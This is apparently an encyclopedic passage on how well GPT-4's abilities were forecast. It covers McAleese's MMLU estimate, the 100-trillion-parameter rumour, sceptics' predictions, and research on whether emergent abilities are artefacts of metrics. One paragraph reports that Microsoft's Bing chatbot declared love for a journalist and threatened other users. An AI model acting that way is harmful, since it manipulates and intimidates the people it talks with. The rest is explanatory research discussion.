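- **Loss.** DeepMind's formula, with its original constants, gave 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873.
- **Score.** He fitted a straight line to the calculated losses and MMLU scores of earlier models, and read off the score for a loss of 1.873.

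The five models in his table give the line

MMLU score (%) = 459 − 203 × loss,

so a fall of 0.01 in the loss adds about two points. The original post has a forecast of 78.9%. McAleese gives it as 79.4% in his *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

His guess at the compute was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. Repeating the same steps with a better guess would show how much this mattered. McAleese's post includes a table of the best model size and amount of data for various compute budgets, and one row's budget is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

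| | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's forecast | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | 175 billion | 4 trillion | 1.873 | 78.9% |
| Same method, more compute | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 280 billion | 11 trillion | 1.834 | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | about 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | about 13 trillion (second-hand) | unpublished | 86.4% |

With roughly the right compute, the method comes within a point of the actual score, so McAleese's bad guess at the compute is enough to explain the miss. He suspected that the cause was ignoring improvements in algorithms.

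An error of less than one point is partly luck, because the line misses two of the five models it was fitted to by much more. It predicts about 53% for GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, and 54% for Gopher, which scored 60%. An error of seven points on a new model would not be unusual. The loss formula also contained the mistake that Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024. And the line cannot be right for much better models, because it reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, which is still above the lowest loss the formula allows.

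McAleese made a conversion error when he tried to check his loss forecast. OpenAI's graph shows a final loss of about 1.2 bits per word on its internal code, which he converted to 1.73 in natural-logarithm units by dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) instead of multiplying. The correct figure is 0.83, but it could not have tested his forecast either, because it measures loss on code.

McAleese called his forecast of 79.4% fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the true score of 86.4%. A commenter objected that he had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the actual 13.6%. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides the seven-point gap by GPT-4's score and the second divides it by GPT-4's error rate, which is much smaller.

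The error rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the model will be wrong. It is also a better guide near the top of a scale, where going from 91% to 99% looks like a small gain but removes eight of every nine errors. How good a forecast looks also depends on the starting point. McAleese predicted 35.5 of the 42.5 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-3, which is quite good. But the record at the time was 75.2%, from a fine-tuned version of PaLM, and he predicted only 4.2 of the 11.2 points by which GPT-4 beat it.

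His forecasts were less accurate on things that no scaling law covers. He expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 also accepted images. He expected an input limit of 8,192 tokens, which was right for one version, but OpenAI also offered one with a limit of 32,768. He also expected GPT-4 to use only about 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, so he thought it was unlikely to improve on GPT-3 as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, unless new abilities emerged.

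### The 100 trillion parameters

Far more people heard a much simpler forecast, that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. It goes back to August 2021, when Wired published Will Knight's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, about hardware from the startup Cerebras. In the article, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that from talking to OpenAI he understood GPT-4 would be about that size and would not be ready for several years. Cerebras was promoting hardware that it said could run a network with 120 trillion connections, so Feldman had an interest in the idea that customers would soon need a network that large.

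In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the newsletter writer who spread the figure later explained how he had done so. In September 2021 he published an article with the claim in its title, which about 100,000 people viewed. Altman denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meeting, but asked attendees not to share what he said. The writer published a correction in April 2022 and added a warning to the original article, but this did little to stop the claim spreading. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, people shared charts on social media that showed GPT-3 as a tiny dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Two such posts alone had 5 million views.

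By then, anyone who knew the Chinchilla results had good reason to doubt the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. According to the table in McAleese's post, compute-optimal training of a model a tenth that size would take 3.87 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,800 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, the rumour was too high by a factor of more than fifty.

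In January 2023 Altman was asked about such claims at an event held by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. He called the rumour mill ridiculous and, Tech Monitor reported, said it had been running at that volume for six months. He said people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the general abilities of a person, which OpenAI did not have. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* adds that Altman called the parameter figures "complete bullshit", and that Ilya Sutskever posted a parody of the chart.

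Altman had a commercial reason to lower expectations before a launch, but he was right that the rumoured parameter count was false. Even if it had been true, it would have been a poor guide to GPT-4's abilities, since Chinchilla had outperformed a model four times its size.

### What the sceptics expected

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and said that everyone he knew who had tried GPT-4 was impressed. But he expected it to have essentially the same design as GPT-3, so he thought people would find many of the old problems once the initial excitement passed and they looked more carefully. He made seven predictions.

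| Marcus's prediction | GPT-4 at release | Models up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It will make stupid errors that are hard to anticipate | Right | Errors are rarer but still hard to anticipate |
| Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable | Right | Wrong for much of mathematics, less clear for the rest |
| It will often make things up fluently | Right, though less often than GPT-3.5 | Less common, but it still happens |
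| Other programs will not be able to rely on its output | Mostly right | Largely wrong |
| It will not be an AGI, and could not drive a car or win at the game Diplomacy unaided | Right | Depends on the definition of AGI |
| Getting models to follow human values will remain unsolved | Right | Still right |
| Scaling will turn out to be only part of the route to AGI | Too early to judge | Still open |

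At release, the first six predictions were right or mostly right. GPT-4's weak scores on the AMC 10 and on hard Leetcode problems fit the second. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers, but warned users to take great care with its output. People had also already seen some of its recklessness in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed users in February by declaring its love for one journalist and threatening other people. Microsoft revealed on the day of GPT-4's release that the chatbot ran on an early version of the model.

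Some of the predictions have held up better than others. In 2023, programmers who connected GPT-4 to other software often had to deal with output in the wrong format. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best system completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of simple work on a computer. These tasks require output that other programs can act on. In mathematics, Planned Obsolescence predicted in January 2026 that no AI would get a paper into a top journal that year. Later that year, it described AI proving dozens of obscure theorems and expressed doubt that the prediction would hold.

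Marcus judged at the start of 2025 that his predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, though the seventh was still pending. He also reissued the essay before GPT-5 came out. He explained at the end that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines, and said he had been "right on the money" the first time.

Marcus could reuse the list, which suggests that the weaknesses were persistent, but also that his predictions were loose. He did not predict how often GPT-4 would fail. A model that makes a foolish mistake in one answer out of five and a model that makes one in five hundred would both confirm the first prediction, although they are very different to use. Marcus correctly identified the kinds of mistake GPT-4 would make, but a reader could not have used his list to predict that its MMLU score would be 86% instead of 75%, or that it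 would pass the bar exam.

Nostalgebraist, who had called GPT-3 disappointing, refused to give numbers. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022, he argued that nobody could make a numerical forecast that was more than trivially informed. He cited the mixture of smooth and sudden gains on BIG-bench, the strong effect of task choice and wording on results, and the weak relation between the order in which skills arrive and how hard they seem. For example, GPT-3 became a good translator before it could do simple arithmetic. He considered predicting that GPT-4 would be unable to read Morse code, which no earlier GPT model could do, but realised he had no reason to think that this required a larger scale than GPT-4's.

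He predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". For at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, such as advertising copy and help with coding, and in about the same amounts. He thought the obstacle was that people did not yet know how to use language models, not that the models were too small. Someone who knew how to get the most out of GPT-3 would find it more useful than others would find GPT-4. In his view, human-feedback training only hid this difficulty by giving the model a friendly character that improvised answers about what it could do.

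He proposed OpenAI's revenue as a test. The company was projecting dramatic growth for 2023 and 2024, and he wrote that either the projection or his prediction would come true, but not both. Revenue grew even faster than projected, so by his own test he was wrong about the amount of use. Revenue is weaker evidence about the kind of use, since much of it came from individual ChatGPT subscribers. Steinhardt's and McAleese's forecasts also count against his claim about numbers, at least for average scores on a broad benchmark. The claim is much stronger for individual skills, which were his examples.

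### A quiz about a finished model

Predicting what GPT-4 could do was difficult even after its release. In August 2023 the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini published an online quiz, described in Carlini (2023), *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. The quiz has 28 tasks, including a chess move, a crossword and a restaurant bill, and players estimate the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 solved each one. Answers are scored like a language model's loss on a single token, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.69.

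The players did badly. Carlini's results page shows that the average score of other players was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 tasks. The two exceptions were naming the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average over all the tasks was 1.40.

People could have produced these averages even if they were usually right, because a few overconfident mistakes make an average much worse. Someone who gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome scores 6.9 on that task. A player who picked the right outcome on 80% of the tasks, but was 99.9% sure every time, would score about 1.38. The results are therefore good evidence of overconfidence, and weaker evidence that people misjudged GPT-4's abilities. Carlini also chose the tasks, and invited people to send him questions that revealed surprising strengths or weaknesses. A random sample of ordinary requests would probably have been easier to predict.

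### Reactions after 14 March 2023

Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, described for Fortune a demonstration held the day before the article appeared. GPT-4 summarised an article about itself using only words that began with G, which Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said GPT-3.5 would have failed to do. GPT-4 also calculated a couple's tax from a passage of the tax code in about a second, but Kahn could not check the answer. He noted that machine-learning experts were already questioning GPT-4's exam results. Aaron Kalb, of the software company Alation, told him that until GPT-4 made things up no more often than a human expert, it was probably still unsuitable for questions the user could not already answer.

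For many users, the difference from GPT-3.5 was modest. OpenAI said the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and showed mainly on harder tasks. When OpenAI had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from its users, they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2%. Someone who had used ChatGPT for everyday questions and expected another shock of the same size could easily have been disappointed. Some people who followed the scaling laws thought GPT-4 had performed about as well as the trend implied, and were puzzled that others were so surprised.

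The most enthusiastic response came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had been testing an early version of GPT-4 for months, and on 22 March they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. They gave it unusual tasks that it was unlikely to have memorised, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. They also described clear failures, especially on problems that required planning ahead. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, told The New York Times that he had started out very sceptical.

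Their method was suited to showing whether GPT-4 could do something new, but not how often it succeeded, and the researchers admitted that it was informal and subjective. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI had trained the model further before releasing it. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accused large companies of using the research paper format for publicity. Marcus objected that nobody could tell what was new to the model while OpenAI kept its training data secret. The paper contained many of the impressive demonstrations and persistent errors he had expected.

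A week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave unpredictability as one reason, describing a dangerous race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". It was about future models, so a person could sign it without being especially impressed by GPT-4.

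The signatories had expected very different things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate committee that July that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He said they now believed it could arrive within two decades, possibly within a few years. Marcus also signed, although GPT-4 had not changed his opinion of language models. He was worried about millions of people using a system that was unreliable in the ways he had predicted.

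Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks goes back to the 1970s, did not sign, but he left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but now he suspected that they already had a better way of learning. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He had also been struck by Google's PaLM, which, a year before GPT-4 came out, could explain why a joke was funny.

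## Whether sudden gains come from the choice of metric

A month after the open letter of March 2023 warned of "emergent capabilities", Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University questioned whether the known examples were real. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had improved gradually, and that researchers had made the gains look sudden by giving credit only for fully correct answers.

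The dispute that followed mixes two questions, because calling an ability emergent can mean that the model itself changed abruptly or that nobody could have predicted when the ability would become good enough to use. Schaeffer and colleagues included both in their definition of emergence as a sharp change at an unforeseeable model size, but most of their evidence is about sharpness.

### The probability of a whole answer

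Suppose a model has to write a five-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. The average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

| p | Wrong tokens, on average | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

Raising p, the probability that each token is correct, from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 3 percentage points to the score for whole answers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 points, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 45, although that increase is only half as large. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the rise in p throughout.

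Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to the scaling laws. If the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then p = e^(−loss), and an answer of K tokens is fully right with probability

p^K = exp(−K × (c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming results has the same form, with compute in place of N. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis the curve stays near zero and then climbs, and the longer the answer, the longer the flat stretch.

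Small tests make gains look even more sudden. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 1,000 questions it would usually score zero and seem unable to do the task. If the developer then trains only one much larger model, the graph also leaves out most of the improvement between the two models.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the tokens of a real answer are not independent. For example, a model that fails to carry a one gets a digit wrong for a reason that will recur in other sums. They used the formula as an approximation and tested its implications.

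### Three tests

The first test was on arithmetic, where GPT-3 had produced the best-known jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, each preceded by two solved examples. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. By this measure, the improvement was smooth. With extra test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell by roughly the same factor for each additional digit, as the formula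 implies.

It is hard to judge the shape of a curve from four models, particularly when the last is 26 times as large as the one before. They did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI had tested in 2020. Its results suggest that the metric explains only part of the jump in three-digit addition. If we treat a sum as three independent digits, the cube root of a model's accuracy gives its probability of getting one digit right. That probability is between 0.13 and 0.21 for the six models up to 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. It rises by about 0.08 across the six smaller models, whose sizes span a more than fiftyfold range, and by 0.23 with the next doubling in size. So the curve still bends sharply upwards after the correction, though the calculation is rough because carrying makes the digits depend on one another.

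*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises other objections to this test. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, instead of 9724, has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so token edit distance may measure how closely an answer resembles the correct one more than skill at arithmetic. The review also points out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like just another step in a gradual increase.

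The second test used published results on BIG-bench. If an ability really appears at a certain size, it should appear under any reasonable metric, but at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible sudden gain. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, four metrics did, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise.

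The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use each metric. If most tasks use those two metrics, most sudden gains will occur under them whatever the cause. Some of the other metrics, such as scores for gender bias, apply only to special kinds of task. The review also calls the cutoff for a sudden gain too strict. By its account, Schaeffer and colleagues required the overall gain to be more than 100 times the median step between models, but if four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the overall gain would be only 8.5 times the median step.

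A direct comparison of metrics on the same outputs is more persuasive. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared, but there were only three such tasks, according to the review.

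They also warned that some jumps may be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few curves are likely to look sudden even if nothing unusual has happened. (They put the number of combinations at roughly a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced sudden gains in small networks that process images. Some networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear all at once. Other networks classified handwritten characters or digits and got credit only if they classified every image in a set correctly. With sets of ten, a network that is right on 80% of single images scores about 11%, and one that is right on 95%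 scores about 60%.

The image experiments prove that a metric can make gradual progress look sudden, but they cannot prove that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where they wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones seem to come from the analysis.

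### Thresholds under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. The results for 28 smaller models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same curves.

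On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell to the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but like the loss on right answers, it can improve merely because a model becomes less confident in its guesses. A model that gives each of four options a 25% probability has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and none of the models did better than that before the threshold.

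This weakens the LaMDA comparison, since a smooth Brier curve may partly reflect better-judged confidence. But in Du and colleagues' results, scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than leaping. The researchers used continuous metrics only for the two multiple-choice exams, so it is unclear whether exact-match scoring produced the flat stretch in GSM8K. The reason for the threshold is also unclear. Question format is unlikely to explain it, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are harder.

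Loss is an incomplete guide to ability. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models with the same perplexity but very different downstream performance. Losses measured on different text are also not comparable, so a developer who uses other text cannot assume that the same threshold will appear at a loss of 2.2.

The review describes a cleaner case of sudden change, from Gu and colleagues (2025). They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages and tested how much of the biographies a model learned. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, it learned almost nothing from them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times. The transition was also sharp in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous metric. They suggest that because a model has limited capacity, below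 the threshold it does better by using that capacity for other text. The facts were artificial, but the experiment is strong evidence that sharp transitions can occur without being caused by the scoring rule.

A much broader survey by Sun and Wang (2025), also described in the review, seems to suggest the opposite. They analysed the public scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12. Average scores changed continuously with model size, though not always upwards, and on the harder benchmarks the gains became unpredictable beyond about 84 billion parameters. However, averaging across models is likely to miss sudden changes within a family of models. If one developer's models improve abruptly at 5 billion parameters, another's at 10 billion and a third's at 20 billion, the overall average rises gradually.

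### Solved examples in place of new abilities

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation that does not depend on the metric. They suspected that many supposedly separate abilities were a single ability to work out a task from examples in the input. They tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The two exceptions tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the grammar of sentences with nonsense words.

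If Lu and colleagues are right, GPT-3-era models gained fewer new abilities than the lists of emergent tasks suggest. Analogies, logic puzzles and word problems should not count as separate surprises if they all depended on few-shot prompting. But the ability to learn from examples in the prompt also improved with scale, as the GPT-3 models had shown on LAMBADA. Lu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of abilities to explain, but they did not show that this one developed gradually or that anyone could have forecast it.

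The review expresses doubt that their conclusion applies to later models, which solve difficult mathematics and science questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a model with no examples, with examples, and with instructions only. It also recommends treating the form of the prompt as part of what is being measured. A threshold found with one kind of prompt may not exist with another.

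### Luck in individual training runs

Zhao and colleagues found that whether their small transformers succeeded at long additions depended on the random seed. In a February 2026 version of their paper, they argued that both sides had overlooked this variation. If 30% of the runs reach 90% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, even though no run scores close to that.

The two groups of runs remained separate under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over all the answers. This is a good substitute for exact match because one bad token is enough to make an answer wrong. The 80 altered copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 model were also divided in their loss on MMLU questions, and a single group would look so divided less than one time in a thousand. In another version of that experiment, with less MMLU material in the training data, groups were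 visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The 80 copies' ordinary training loss, however, formed a single, smooth group. A forecast of that loss could therefore be accurate for every copy and still fail to predict which ones would learn the format of the exam.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in grammar. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a superficial rule about word order. In one experiment, three-layer networks got about 70% of new sentences right. The six-layer networks were more consistent. Most got 100%, but some got 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule.

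These results count against the claim that continuous metrics will smooth out every breakthrough. They also fit poorly with the view that an ability becomes available at a particular size. The addition experiments did show a real minimum, since networks with a single layer never succeeded, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became typical. The share of runs that succeed changes gradually beneath the jump, but a developer who can afford only one run cannot observe this.

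Some writers think that graphs of scores are the wrong evidence for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, compares neural networks with the weather, because tiny differences in their starting state can have large effects. He cites an experiment in which altering a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ changed a network as much as choosing all its weights afresh. In his view, an ability is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple parts and cannot be reduced to their individual behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that Krakauer and colleagues (2025) ask for evidence of a new mechanism inside the model, simple enough to explain its behaviour without reference to every weight. By that standard, a jump on a graph is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the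 137 abilities on Wei's list. It would help forecasters only if they could detect the mechanism before the scores rose.

### Gradual change and advance warning

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact correctness. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, as is a program that almost runs. Partial credit for such answers may reveal progress, but it does not show when a user can start relying on the model.

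In the five-token example, suppose a developer has two models with p of 0.5 and 0.8, and knows that p will keep rising gradually. The next model's p could be any of the values below.

| p in the next model | Five-token answers fully right | Twenty-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% |

Every row continues the gradual trend. If the developer's customers need nine answers out of ten to be right, only the last row is good enough for short answers, and none is for long ones. And p may never reach 0.98. A model that never learns to carry a one could level off at 0.9, which is too low for these customers. To predict when the model will become useful, the developer needs an accurate formula for p as a function of compute and must know when somebody will pay for that much compute.

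A change can also be abrupt but predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. If Du and colleagues' threshold is reliable, a developer can combine it with a scaling law. For a fixed amount of data they write the loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when the number of parameters is

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The estimated model size is sensitive to errors in the floor, η. With an exponent of 0.35, reaching a threshold 0.35 above the floor requires a model almost one and a half times as large as reaching one 0.40 above it. More seriously, the developer learns where the threshold is only after training a model that has passed it.

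Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast exact-match scores directly. They agreed with Wei that a substitute metric gives little information about the score people want, so they kept exact-match scoring and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until it succeeds, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt K, the estimated pass rate is 1/K. The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses would hide small differences in pass rate.

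The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a separate curve for each question, of the same form as the p^K formula, to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They then used these curves to predict the largest model's average pass rate. For questions that the small models never solved, they used the loss on the correct answer to help with the estimate.

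| Benchmark and series | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programming, series 1 | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval programming, series 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date questions, series 2 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Films from emojis, series 2 | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The emoji task had been a standard example of emergence, and ordinary tests had recorded only zeros for small models. Hu and colleagues showed that at least some of those zeros hid steady progress, which strongly supports Schaeffer and colleagues. The results are modest as forecasts, though. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times the compute, while OpenAI claimed to have forecast GPT-4's programming results over a thousandfold increase in compute. A pass rate of 0.3% is also far too low to be useful, and the experiment does not show whether the same curve would continue to 50%.

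On other tasks the curve did not hold even at this scale. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, using 20 questions from each. On five, the pass rate grew increasingly faster than the formula, which they called "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models' pass rates were too low to measure, even with 100,000 attempts. The researchers fitted curves to these tasks after the fact and did not claim to be able to predict performance on them.

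One common explanation for sudden gains is that a task has several steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot cause the acceleration if each step follows the formula. For a task with several steps, −ln(pass rate) is the sum of the values for the steps. Suppose two tenfold increases in model size lower this value from 8 to 0.8 to 0.08 for an easy step, and from 2 to 1 to 0.5 for a hard step. The total falls from 10 to 1.8 to 0.58. The first increase divides it by 5.6 and the second by only 3.1, because the hard step, which improves more slowly, now makes up most of the total. The pass rate still jumps from almost zero to 17% and then 56%, but progress measured by the formula is slowing down.

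Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and succeeds if the best of them does. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better than the original formula, but it also has more constants to adjust. They described their check as superficial.

If the explanation is right, forecasters could miss a large gain even with perfect measurements. Suppose that across three successive models, −ln(pass rate) falls from 10 to 8 to 6.4 for one mechanism and from 40 to 8 to 1.6 for another, so each improves by a constant factor. The pass rate of the better mechanism is 0.005% in the first model and 0.03% in the second. A forecaster who measured both pass rates perfectly and extended the curve would predict 0.17% for the third model, but the actual pass rate would be 20%.

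## Forecasting benchmark scores from compute and loss

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming results because its small models occasionally solved each of the problems. Since 2024, researchers have tried to forecast scores on multiple-choice exams, written mathematics and tasks that small models cannot do at all. Many of their methods first predict the loss.

### From compute to loss to score

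In the two-step method, a developer first fits a scaling law to small models and extends it to predict the larger model's loss. The developer then fits a curve relating loss to benchmark score and uses it to predict the larger model's score. McAleese's forecast of GPT-4 worked this way, but he used a straight line for the second step, which eventually passes 100%. An S-shaped curve avoids this because it levels off at both ends.

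Take an invented test with four options per question. Let C be training compute, as a multiple of what the smallest model used, and suppose that the two fitted curves are

loss on the right answers = 0.5 + 1.5 × C^(−0.1)

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(8 × (loss − 1.25))).

| Compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.69 | 27% |
| 100 | 1.45 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 83% |

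If the developer has trained the first three models, the last two rows are forecasts. They depend heavily on the loss. A loss forecast 0.05 too high for the fourth model would lower its predicted score from 62% to 55%, while the same error for the smallest model would change its score by less than 0.1 points. Forecasts from only the first two models would be much less reliable, because many different S-shaped curves pass close to their scores of 25% and 27%.

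*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) credits this approach to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Both used the loss on the task itself as the middle step. This makes sense for rare skills, which hardly affect the loss on general text.

Other researchers predict scores from the loss on general text, since models with the same loss tend to get the same scores whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this holds even across network designs, as long as the training data stays the same. OpenAI changed the data between generations, so a curve relating loss to score in GPT-3's family might not have applied to GPT-4.

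David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is one of the papers that extrapolate scores from compute or loss using straight or S-shaped curves. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues cite it among the evidence that such forecasts can be very accurate once models have started to improve at a task.

Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that averages over many benchmarks are easier to forecast than single tasks. This is partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If forecasts for 40 tasks were each off by about 10 points, independently of one another, the forecast of the average would be off by only about 10/√40, or 1.6 points. Real errors are not independent, because a loss forecast that is too high lowers every predicted score. An accurate average is also little help in predicting whether the next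 model will be able to do a particular task.

### The wrong options on a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice score is hard to forecast even when the model's probability for the right answer improves on schedule. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of such scores one step at a time:

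1. The model gives the right option a loss, which falls fairly regularly with compute.
2. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss turns it into a probability. The model compares the option here with everything else it could have written, so this probability may be small.
3. The tester divides by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. The model gets a mark if the right option has the largest share.

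The first two steps depend only on the right option, but the last two also depend on the wrong ones. Here are three invented models of increasing size answering the same question:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Loss on the right option | 3.22 | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Probability of the other two together | 3% | 2% | 4% |
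| Right option's share | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right option doubles from each model to the next, but the medium-sized model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rises even more. With four options, a model always answers correctly if the right option has more than 50% of the total probability assigned to the options, and always incorrectly if it has less than 25%. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

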